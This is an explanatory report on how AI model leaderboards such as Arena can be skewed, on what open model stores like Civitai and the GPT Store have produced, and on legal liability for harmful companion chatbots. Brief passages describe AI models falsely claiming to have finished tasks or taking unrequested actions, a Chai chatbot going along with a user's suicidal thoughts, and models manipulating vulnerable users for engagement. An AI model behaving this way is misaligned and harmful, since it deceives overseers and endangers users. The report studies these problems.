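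Arena's April 2026 rules address the Llama 4 problem, in which Maverick's rank was based on a customised version and was a poor guide to the model people could use. A company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the board until it can test the public version. More votes alone would not have corrected Maverick's rank, because voters may really have liked the customised version.

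Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. Laboratories still receive the scores of unreleased variants privately. Arena says pre-release testing benefits its users by giving them early access to new models and influence over which ones are released.

### Learning what voters ask

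Companies whose models appear often on Arena also collect more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to that model. Other companies often had to request data from Arena and could get only 20% of the data involving their models.

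To find out what this data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
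|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at the kind of task that Arena's users set, but no more knowledgeable. Arena's objection to the AI judge is fair, and human voters might have been less impressed. But rankings on Arena-Hard have had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, so some gain with voters is likely. The researchers call this uneven improvement overfitting. It could also be ordinary progress, since a model that has learned from real requests may better serve the people who make them, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that.

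Live prompts mostly prevent developers from preparing for the test, as intended. But 7.3% of the prompts in a sample from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, so a company with one month's prompts has already seen a small part of the next month's test.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%. Arena's formula treats old results as if they still applied, but a retired model doesn't receive newer prompts. In the paper's simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired.

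### How unrelated models can move a rank

Even a leaderboard that treats every company alike has a weakness in its formula. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace it to the Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

Suppose 55 voters rank three models B, A, C, and 45 rank them A, C, B. If only A and B compete, B wins by 55 votes to 45. If C also competes, and each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, B gets 110 points (2 from each of the 55) and A gets 145 (1 from each of the 55 and 2 from each of the 45). A now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

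The Bradley–Terry model behaves in much the same way, because it implicitly orders models by their average win rate against all the others. More copies of C would increase A's advantage. Each win for C over B also helps A, even though A wasn't in that vote, because it lowers B's score.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how far someone could push a model up the ranking with a public dataset of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models:

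| What the manipulator adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, including votes on other models | 15 to 20 places, depending on the strategy |
| Copies of an unrelated model | 15 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit the favoured model | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

Most models moved much less than this. Copies usually raised a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined method. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, about a tenth of the dataset, but fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes could raise many models by two or three places.

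The researchers did not try any of this on a live leaderboard, for ethical reasons. Arena's main text board has more than 5 million votes, and the number of added votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. Two per cent of that total is about 100,000 votes, which would be hard to cast unnoticed. Arena's code and search boards are closer in size to the dataset, so they are easier targets.

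A small gain in score can move a model up several places when many rivals score only slightly higher. On the November 2026 board, the 29 models ranked above thirtieth place were all within 45 points of it.

Some of the distortion happens without cheating. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and found that its presence could move another model up or down by up to four places relative to the rest. Part of this was chance, since removing the same number of votes at random also moved ranks, but for some families the effect was larger than chance could explain.

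The simplest defence is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once. A platform can also sort prompts into groups, such as languages, and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of one kind of prompt has little effect on the ranking. The researchers suggest verifying accounts and checking for people whose votes always help the same model to counter dishonest voting.

They also propose changing the formula to give more weight to wins by models that do well overall. Nauru applies a similar idea in its parliamentary elections, using a variant of the Borda count in which first place earns one point, second place a half, third place a third and so on. The order near the bottom of a ballot then matters much less. In the researchers' tests, the new formula cut the largest rise due to added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to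 2.81.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A close ranking can also depend on a few honest votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the time of GPT-4, they needed to remove two, or 0.003%.

GPT-4-1106-preview, which ranked second, had lost once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a score more than a loss to an equal, so removing these two losses moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place.

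The researchers searched for the two most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have changed which model ranked first. The old and new top models were also both versions of GPT-4, so a user who trusted the ranking and chose the wrong one lost little. Sports rankings can be nearly as sensitive to a few results. With the same method, the researchers found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

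The ranking on MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of the 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7%. Better judges and questions may explain this, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and rankings are generally more stable when scores are further apart.

Arena also calculates ranks from the margins of error, so models it can't tell apart share a place. This reports close results more honestly, but on some boards, removing a small fraction of the votes still meant that the top model no longer held first place alone.

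### Style

Voters reward presentation as well as content. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models, the Arena version of Maverick answered the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

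People who chose at random would disagree about half the time, so if this figure is right, Surge AI could learn almost nothing about quality from the votes. That is hard to reconcile with the good agreement between voters and experts that Chiang and colleagues found. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) quotes Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, saying that the two companies compete "for the same dollar".

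Arena introduced a correction called style control in 2024. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(s_i-s_j)+\beta\cdot(z_i-z_j)\right]}}.$$

$s$ is a model's score without the effect of style, $z$ lists an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and $\beta$ is the weight voters give to each of these features. Fitting $s$ and $\beta$ together estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

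The correction works only for features that Arena measures, so a convincing made-up claim or subtle flattery can still win votes. Correcting for length may also take away some of the credit a better model deserves, if its answers are longer because it explains more.

### Who pays Arena

Arena sells services to the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it began offering AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of models' performance, based on its users' feedback. The Next Web reports that this service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so they could cut back at any time. In October, Arena raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

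Studies of Arena's earlier votes can't show whether payment affects a model's rank, because their data come from before the paid service began. Arena has a strong reason not to sell places on the leaderboard, since its analyses would be worth little if nobody trusted the rankings. Commercial pressure seems more likely to affect its rules. For example, publishing the scores of unsuccessful variants would make the ranking more informative, but laboratories might then buy fewer tests. Arena also has little competition that might push it to publish them, since Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public votes, closed in March 2026.

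Arena has also started to measure behavior that votes don't capture. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes its new alignment ranking, which is based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary version, although none were in the overall top ten in November. Popularity with voters appears to be a poor guide to whether a model will report its work truthfully.

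### Contests scored by engagement

Chai's contest now uses pairwise votes, so it shares most of Arena's problems. A contest scored on conversation length or retention would share some of them.

Luck distorts rankings by engagement as much as rankings by votes. Suppose that 1,000 equally good models average 20 messages per conversation, with a standard deviation of 30, and each gets 10,000 conversations. The standard error is 0.3 messages, and the top model's average would be about 3.2 standard errors too high, or roughly one message. This 5% error is larger than the 4% that model B gained by manipulating vulnerable users in the earlier example. The platform can remove the error by testing the leaders again on new users.

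Developers in these marketplaces also have unequal access to data. A developer who submits many models receives more conversations and ratings to learn from, and a platform that sends extra traffic to the leading models gives their developers even more.

Meta's substitution would not work on Chai, because the platform runs the model that the developer submits. But if a version built to please voters won the contest, users would get that version.

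If each model has its own users, adding copies of unrelated models can't change how two others compare on average conversation length, because each average comes only from that model's conversations. When a platform mixes several models in one conversation, as Chai does, a model's figures depend partly on the other models in the mix. Averages also give heavy users extra weight, which a platform can limit by capping how much any one conversation counts.

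Unlike Arena, Chai has paid its developers instead of charging them, so it has less reason to favour particular entrants. But Chai earns more when people use the app more, which gives it little reason to adopt a metric that would rank a less engaging model first.

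## What open stores of third-party models have produced

Chai publishes little about the models that developers have submitted to it. Stores of chatbots and image models are easier to study, and researchers have counted what people upload to them for money or an audience. Much of it is useful or harmless, but researchers have also found copied bots, phishing tools and thousands of models for making images of real women, apparently without their consent. A store can end up with harmful or copied models because users want them, because the store rewards developers for uploading them, or because it fails to remove them. The remedy depends on the cause, since changing how a store pays developers will do little if people would upload the same models for free.

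### Civitai's bounties

Civitai opened in late 2022 as a place to share fine-tuned image models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how users could rate, like and comment on them. The site's currency, Buzz, sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend it to generate images and tip creators. In autumn 2023 Civitai added bounties, in which users describe a model or image they want and offer Buzz for the best submissions.

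Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025, 84% of which had led to an award. Most asked for a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that lets a base model draw something it could not draw well before. About 30% of all bounties were for fictional characters, and others were for particular art styles, clothes or scenery. A large firm has little reason to train a separate model for each of these, so the store met specialised demand in the way supporters of marketplaces hope.

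Adult content accounted for 48% of requests, and its weekly share passed half in September 2024. Demand explains this better than the payment rule does. Requesters chose what to pay for, and they paid only slightly more on average for adult requests ($6.00) than for others ($5.30), although some may also have paid creators privately. Civitai allowed adult images of imaginary people, so the high share was not mainly a failure of moderation.

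Civitai's moderation failed to stop bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 of them, 289 for women. Soon after bounties began, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported one for a private person with no significant online presence. Civitai banned such bounties in August 2024, but they continued. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, and 10 of those lacked the site's standard notice that images of real people must be safe for work.

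### Models of real people

Bounties were a small part of the supply. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 Civitai models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. The researchers also hand-labelled about 2,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% depicted women. Some subjects were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

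All the "Celebrity" models together had earned about 1.5 million Buzz ($1,500) in tips, or roughly four cents each, so tips were not why creators did this. The total excludes private payments and any share of what users spent on generating images, but it is hard to believe that money motivated the person who uploaded 975 of the models.

Popularity does not explain it either. Hawkins and colleagues' totals for two families of base model, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, imply these average downloads per model on Civitai:

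| Base model | Models of real people | Openly sexual models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 950 | 1,310 | 1,260 |
| Flux | 670 | 2,590 | 1,120 |

Some models belong to both of the first two groups, and the averages are not adjusted for how long each model had been on the site. Even so, a ranking by downloads would probably have ranked models of real people lower and openly sexual Flux models higher. Across both sites, about 84% of the models the researchers labelled belonged to neither group. The true share may be lower, because creators who know the rules have a reason to hide what a model is for.

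Hugging Face does not pay people for downloads of their models, so it offers a rough comparison with Civitai. On Hugging Face, 0.3% of Stable Diffusion models and 14% of Flux models depicted real people, compared with 11% and 35% on Civitai. Payment might account for part of the gap, but Hugging Face also had a stricter written rule about consent and attracted different users. The rise on Hugging Face between Stable Diffusion and Flux models is more informative because it happened without payment. Flux came out in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues think its better images and cheap customisation made models of real people much easier to produce.

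Moderation could work on Civitai when the company took it seriously. The site forbids photorealistic images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Those uploaders faced the same payment rule as everyone else, but they also faced much harsher laws and were probably fewer in number, so Civitai's enforcement may not be the only reason no such models were found. Civitai's rules on real people left an obvious gap because they restricted the example images on a model's page, not what the model could produce after someone downloaded it.

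### Pressure from payment companies

In April 2025, payment companies forced Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content, stop creators from earning money on content depicting real people and make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The effect of ending those earnings is hard to isolate, because Civitai reduced the content's visibility at the same time and removed models depicting real people altogether a month later.

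The April changes did not satisfy the card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by credit card. The day before, Civitai had announced it was removing every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a smaller rival, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

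The ban made the models harder to find but did not destroy them. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and 404 Media later found about 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, roughly a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. These users could not expect payment from either site, which is strong evidence that some of the supply did not depend on the payment rule.

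In October 2025 Civitai turned Civitai Green, its safe-for-work version, into a separate site with its own Buzz, creator payments and credit card processing (Civitai, 2025). The original site continued to allow adult images, which users had to pay for with a different kind of Buzz. The company separated the two markets so that payment companies' objections to one would not cut off money to the other.

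### The GPT Store's missing payments

OpenAI's GPT Store promised to pay developers but mostly failed to do so. Users had already made over 3 million GPTs when it opened in January 2024. Some were plainly useful. For example, OpenAI featured a programming tutor from Khan Academy and a GPT that searched 200 million academic papers.

OpenAI had said it would start paying American builders by engagement within three months. In March it began a test with a small group on undisclosed terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's launches program to pay developers based on usage*. OpenAI's guidance, which a user copied into the forum thread *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, said it was not accepting anyone else. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT Store has Left Some Developers in the Lurch*, summarising an October 2024 *Wired* report, says most small developers were still unpaid and some had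 put advertisements or affiliate links in their GPTs.

Some builders had a reason to want a high rank in OpenAI's GPT Store, because being listed attracted new users. The store listed the top 16 GPTs in each category, each with more than 100,000 conversations, according to *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024). The new users' conversations then helped keep those GPTs at the top, so a better newcomer could go unnoticed.

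Useful work suffered because builders weren't paid. In the forum thread *Any support for GPT builders with large user bases but no monetization?*, a builder who reported about a million users had paid for a server for two years to support GPTs in industries that competitors served badly, and no longer saw any benefit in maintaining them. One complaint can't show how many good GPTs disappeared this way, but advertising and affiliate links favour builders with something to sell over those who only make a good tool.

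The store is closing. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring GPTs on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI wants creators to move their work to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps.

### Poe's change of rule

Poe began paying creators in October 2023 with a share of the revenue from new subscribers their bots brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Quora Launches Monetization for Creators of AI-Powered Bots*. Creators could earn up to $20 per subscriber, according to Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI*. Poe added per-message pricing in April 2024, and its *Bot Monetization API* now also lets a bot charge more for longer or more demanding answers.

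The first rule pays creators when a bot persuades someone to subscribe, while the second pays them for every further message. In that respect, paying per message resembles Chai's old measure of conversation length, but each message costs the user something, so a bot that pads out its conversations gives people a reason to leave. Comparing Poe's bots before and after the change could show whether the payment rule affects what creators build, but nobody seems to have done this.

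### Characters that compete for chats

Character.AI users make characters for one another to talk to, and the site shows each character's popularity by its number of chats. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected the opening messages of 2.1 million characters from about a million creators. Roughly one in four characters came from a particular film, game, book or other fandom. Toxic relationships and arranged marriages recurred as themes, and the messages often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters.

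Toxic relationships are common in novels too, and writing about them is not a sign of harm. Lee and Joseph's sample is also better evidence of what creators offer than of what becomes popular. They began with creators featured on the home page, moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and took up to five random characters from each. The typical character they collected had only 373 interactions. Testing whether counting chats promotes dark romance would require comparing the themes of the most-used characters with those of the rest. Character.AI has responded to concern about its users mainly by restricting who can use it, rather than by changing the ranking. In November 2025 it banned minors from open-ended chat.

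### Copies, bought rank and checks before listing

Popular bots attract imitators. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 3,509 bots across six stores with names that imitated popular ones, and 9,575 cases of cloning. In samples of each, 18.7% of the bots with imitative names and 4.9% of the clones did something malicious, such as phishing or spreading malware. Most of the others may have been made only to draw traffic from popular bots.

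Developers can also gain traffic by faking popularity. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes a GPT whose conversation count grew so fast that automated scripts may have been responsible. Phone app stores had this problem long before. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020) studied campaigns that pay people to install an app. Apps in these campaigns tended to gain installs and appear in Google's top charts, and some went on to raise money from investors. These findings are only correlations, because the developers may have been promoting their apps in other ways at the same time. Some developers may not have known about the paid installs, because a marketing firm can buy them without telling its client.

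Developers also pay fraudulent ranking services directly, and *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (2019) cites the money from a higher rank as a motive. It warns that this fraud can discourage honest developers and make users distrust the charts. Apple bans paid installs, but the study of Google Play can't show whether the ban works.

The obvious defence against harmful entries is to check them before listing them. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store, it announced a review system with human and automated checks. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) describes a test of two stores. The researchers published a bot presented as a task manager on the GPT Store and another presented as a note-taking bot on FlowGPT, a rival. Each contained a file of phishing addresses. The researchers deleted both bots straight after the experiment, so a later check might have caught them had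 they stayed up.

Hou and colleagues also examined the instructions behind thousands of bots and flagged those they considered malicious:

| Store | Bots with instructions to examine | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| Poe | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| FlowGPT | 24,983 | 54.3% |

"Malicious" is too strong a word for many of these bots. The researchers flagged a bot if a language model rated its instructions toxic and the instructions contained at least two words from a list that included "love", "fight" and "power", so a romance or adventure bot could easily qualify. Only 616 bots in the whole study proved able to do things like write malware or phishing messages.

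The researchers extracted the GPTs' instructions themselves, but on Poe they could read only those that creators had chosen to publish. The difference between the GPT Store and Poe may therefore not be due to payment, although Poe paid creators and OpenAI mostly did not. FlowGPT, with by far the highest share, had only rudimentary guidelines for creators, which suggests that weak moderation matters, but it may also have attracted people who wanted what the other stores forbade.

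### When only the reward changed

Separating the effect of a store's payment rule from the effects of demand and moderation requires a store that changed only how it rewarded developers. Facebook came close in February 2008, when it began letting apps send more notifications if people clicked on the ones they had already sent. Outside developers had been able to add games and other apps to the site since May 2007, and they earned money mainly from advertising. Facebook did not vet the apps, and people discovered them through invitations and notifications about what their friends were doing. Before the change, every app could send the same number of notifications per user, so developers gained by spreading their apps as widely as they could, and users grew tired of the spam.

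Claussen, Kretschmer and Mayrhofer, in *The effects of rewarding user engagement*, studied 7,784 apps over twenty weeks around the change. New apps received significantly higher user ratings afterwards. Ratings became more important in determining how many active users an app had, while its number of installations became less important. Developers gained more from updating their apps, and apps lost users more slowly as they aged.

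There was no comparison group, and developers were gaining experience, so ratings might have risen somewhat anyway. Facebook also acted just as users were losing patience with notifications, so demand was not perfectly constant. Still, Facebook had not begun to screen apps, and its audience could not have changed much in a few weeks, so the new rule is the most likely reason that developers started making apps people liked better.

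This supports the case for keeping the competition but changing the reward. It also gives some support to engagement metrics, because Facebook had switched to one. But the old rule was easy to improve on, since it rewarded little except size. An app can also win clicks with a misleading notification, and a high rating does not mean the app was good for its users.

In a newer case, the Chinese social network Weibo began paying users to write annotations that correct misleading posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compares the results with an estimate of what would have happened without payment. There were 71% more active contributors than expected, with a margin of error from 35% to 118%. The quality of annotations hardly changed, and engagement per annotation was much lower than expected.

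If the same happens in a model marketplace, paying developers would bring in many more submissions without improving the typical one. The larger pool could still produce a better winner, but the platform would have to check many more models for harm, which the stores have done poorly so far.

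## Who is responsible when a submitted model does harm

A platform that accepts more models than it can check will sooner or later serve a harmful one. At least four parties will have contributed: the company that released the base model, the outside developer who fine-tuned it, the platform that served it and the app store that distributed the platform's app. Neither American nor European law has a rule for this arrangement, so courts will have to adapt rules made for publishers, manufacturers and app operators. Responsibility will depend largely on what each party knew and could have prevented.

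### What each party controls

On a platform that works like Chai, control divides roughly as follows:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model maker | Its own training data and tests, but not what people do with downloaded copies | The model before release, and its licence | Future releases, but not copies already downloaded |
| Outside developer | Its training data, its score, and the conversations the platform shares | The fine-tuning | Its own entries, if the platform lets it withdraw them |
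| Platform | Every conversation, and which model wrote each reply | The metric, routing, filters and choice among drafts | Any model, at once |
| App store | The app, its declared age rating, and complaints | Its rules for apps | The whole app, but not one model |

The platform has by far the most control. Chai runs submitted models on its own processors, so a developer can't watch a live conversation or step in when one goes wrong. The developer may not know which character the model is playing.

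App stores rely heavily on what developers declare about their apps. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io, which found that 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps (60%) had age ratings that admitted minors. Of the 306 apps on both major stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple. If stores can't rate apps reliably, they are unlikely to notice when one of the models behind an app changes.

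Chai's developers enter under a competition licence, which Chai Research describes on its package page as covering terms of use and competition agreements. Such a contract can settle matters between the platform and the developer, such as who pays a legal bill, but it can't take away an injured user's claim, because the user never signed it. A developer's promise to pay may also be worth little. One of Chai's prize winners was about 17, and in most American states a minor can cancel a contract.

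*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) sets out the company's commitments on content safeguarding, stability and robustness, and operational transparency and traceability. Traceability matters most for deciding who is responsible, because Chai mixes models within a conversation and only the platform's records can show which one wrote a given reply.

### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a health researcher with a wife and two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks confiding in Eliza, a character on Chai. His widow showed the newspaper the conversations, in which Eliza's replies deepened his attachment to the character and went along with the idea of suicide when he raised it. She believes he would still be alive without those conversations.

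Beauchamp told *Vice* that Chai had worked around the clock on a fix, which displayed a message about getting help when a conversation turned to suicide. *Vice* then tested the app and still got harmful answers. Another founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, the research group that released GPT-J, because Chai had made the model more emotional and engaging. He was placing responsibility on the company that fine-tuned the model, which in this case also ran the platform.

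No contest entrant could have made the model, because the man died before Chai opened its developer platform on 4 April 2023. Nobody has published which version of Chai's model answered him. By March 2023, when Irvine and colleagues released their experiments, Chai was testing reward models that favoured replies likely to keep a conversation going, but it is unknown whether one of them chose the replies he read. It is also unclear who wrote Eliza's description, because the app had a default character of that name and users had made others.

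Even complete records wouldn't show what the man would have done without the chatbot. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90 of the roughly one million people who used Chai daily at the time would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. The conversations are much better evidence about Chai's safeguards than about the cause of the death. They suggest the app had no effective response to a user who said he wanted to die.

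### Who should pay for the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In a marketplace, that party is usually the platform. It chooses the metric developers compete on, stores the conversations and can add one filter that covers every model. It also profits from engagement.

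American judges sometimes test for negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party was careless if it skipped a precaution with cost $B$ when

$$B<pL,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is its size. Reading enough conversations to check an entry against a limit of one harmful conversation in 1,000 takes about 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. If one entry in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading would catch it, the check is worthwhile when a dangerous entry does more than $3 million of harm. American regulators value preventing a death at over $10 million, so the check pays for itself if even one dangerous entry in three would otherwise lead to a death. The numbers are rough, but they make it hard for a platform with Chai's revenue to argue that checking its finalists costs too much.

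The best objection to making platforms pay for harm is that they might stop accepting outsiders' models, or accept them only from firms rich enough to reimburse them. Hobbyists would lose their audience, and users would lose whatever hobbyists do better than companies. A platform could limit this loss by giving new models little traffic until it has checked them.

The outside developer chose the training data, often without telling anyone what was in it. If the developer trained a model to agree with everything a character's partner says, nobody was better placed to foresee how it would respond to a suicidal user. But the developer doesn't write the character, choose among the drafts or decide how many people use the model. Most developers also couldn't pay a large claim, so holding them liable would neither compensate the victim nor deter much. The case against a developer is much stronger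 if the platform's feedback included harmful conversations and the developer trained on them anyway.

Base-model makers can reasonably reply that they can't foresee every use of a general model. Meta's licence for Llama forbids using it to promote self-harm, but Meta can't check whether someone with a downloaded copy obeys. Still, some misuse is foreseeable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that releases weights for fine-tuning can therefore expect some people to remove its safeguards by accident. It should at least warn them, and it could supply a test to run afterwards.

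App stores take a commission and can effectively threaten to remove a companion app, which would cut it off from most new customers. But they review apps, and a marketplace can replace its models every day without changing the app. Stores can more reasonably be asked to require a working safety process than be expected to know about a particular model.

### Section 230 and the product cases

In the United States, a platform's first defence may be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect anyone who helped create the information. Courts therefore can't treat a social network as the publisher of a user's post, but Section 230 may not cover a chatbot's reply, because the reply is new text that no user wrote.

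A marketplace could argue that the outside developer provided the information in a model's reply, but that argument would be weak if the developer had never seen the reply.

The developer supplied only the model's weights, while the platform ran the model, gave it a character and chose among its draft responses. The app store has a better claim to protection from liability because it had no part in producing the responses.

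Courts disagree about how far Section 230 protects a service's own choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because they objected to the product's design, not to anyone's message. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 didn't cover. Other courts have protected recommendations. A claim that a contest's metric promoted a dangerous model would resemble both cases, since it concerns how the platform designed its product and what it chose to promote.

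*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, came closest to settling these questions. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to KEYT, she alleged that the company had failed to prevent his inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

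Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds rather than under Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

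Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into the product. A base-model maker that only posts weights for anyone to download has done much less than Google allegedly did, so it faces less risk under this ruling than one that helped a platform adapt the model.

None of this binds other courts, and no jury heard the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* counts five cases in four states and says that Conway dismissed Garcia's case that month while giving the parties time to finish the agreement. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect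 Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the dismissal to October 2026. The two dates could both be right if the January order was provisional. The settlement left the main legal questions open, as *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) anticipated.

### Regulators and state laws

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The seven included Character Technologies but not Chai Research. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, notes that the FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so it wasn't accusing anyone of breaking the law.

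California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. In a marketplace, the operator is the company that runs it. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it is human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. Users it knows to be minors get further protection, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

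An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. The law therefore regulates what a platform does in a crisis but lets it choose models by conversation length.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers fewer products. As Rijo explains, it applies only to chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted personal questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about the user's own life. A role-play app with no memory might fall outside New York's definition but inside California's, which covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs across repeated interactions. New York also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

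Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law also bans manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, which could cover the chatbot replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. This ban comes closer than California's law to regulating what a contest rewards, though only for minors.

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, and fine-tuning counts as modifying. Since January 2026, these defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

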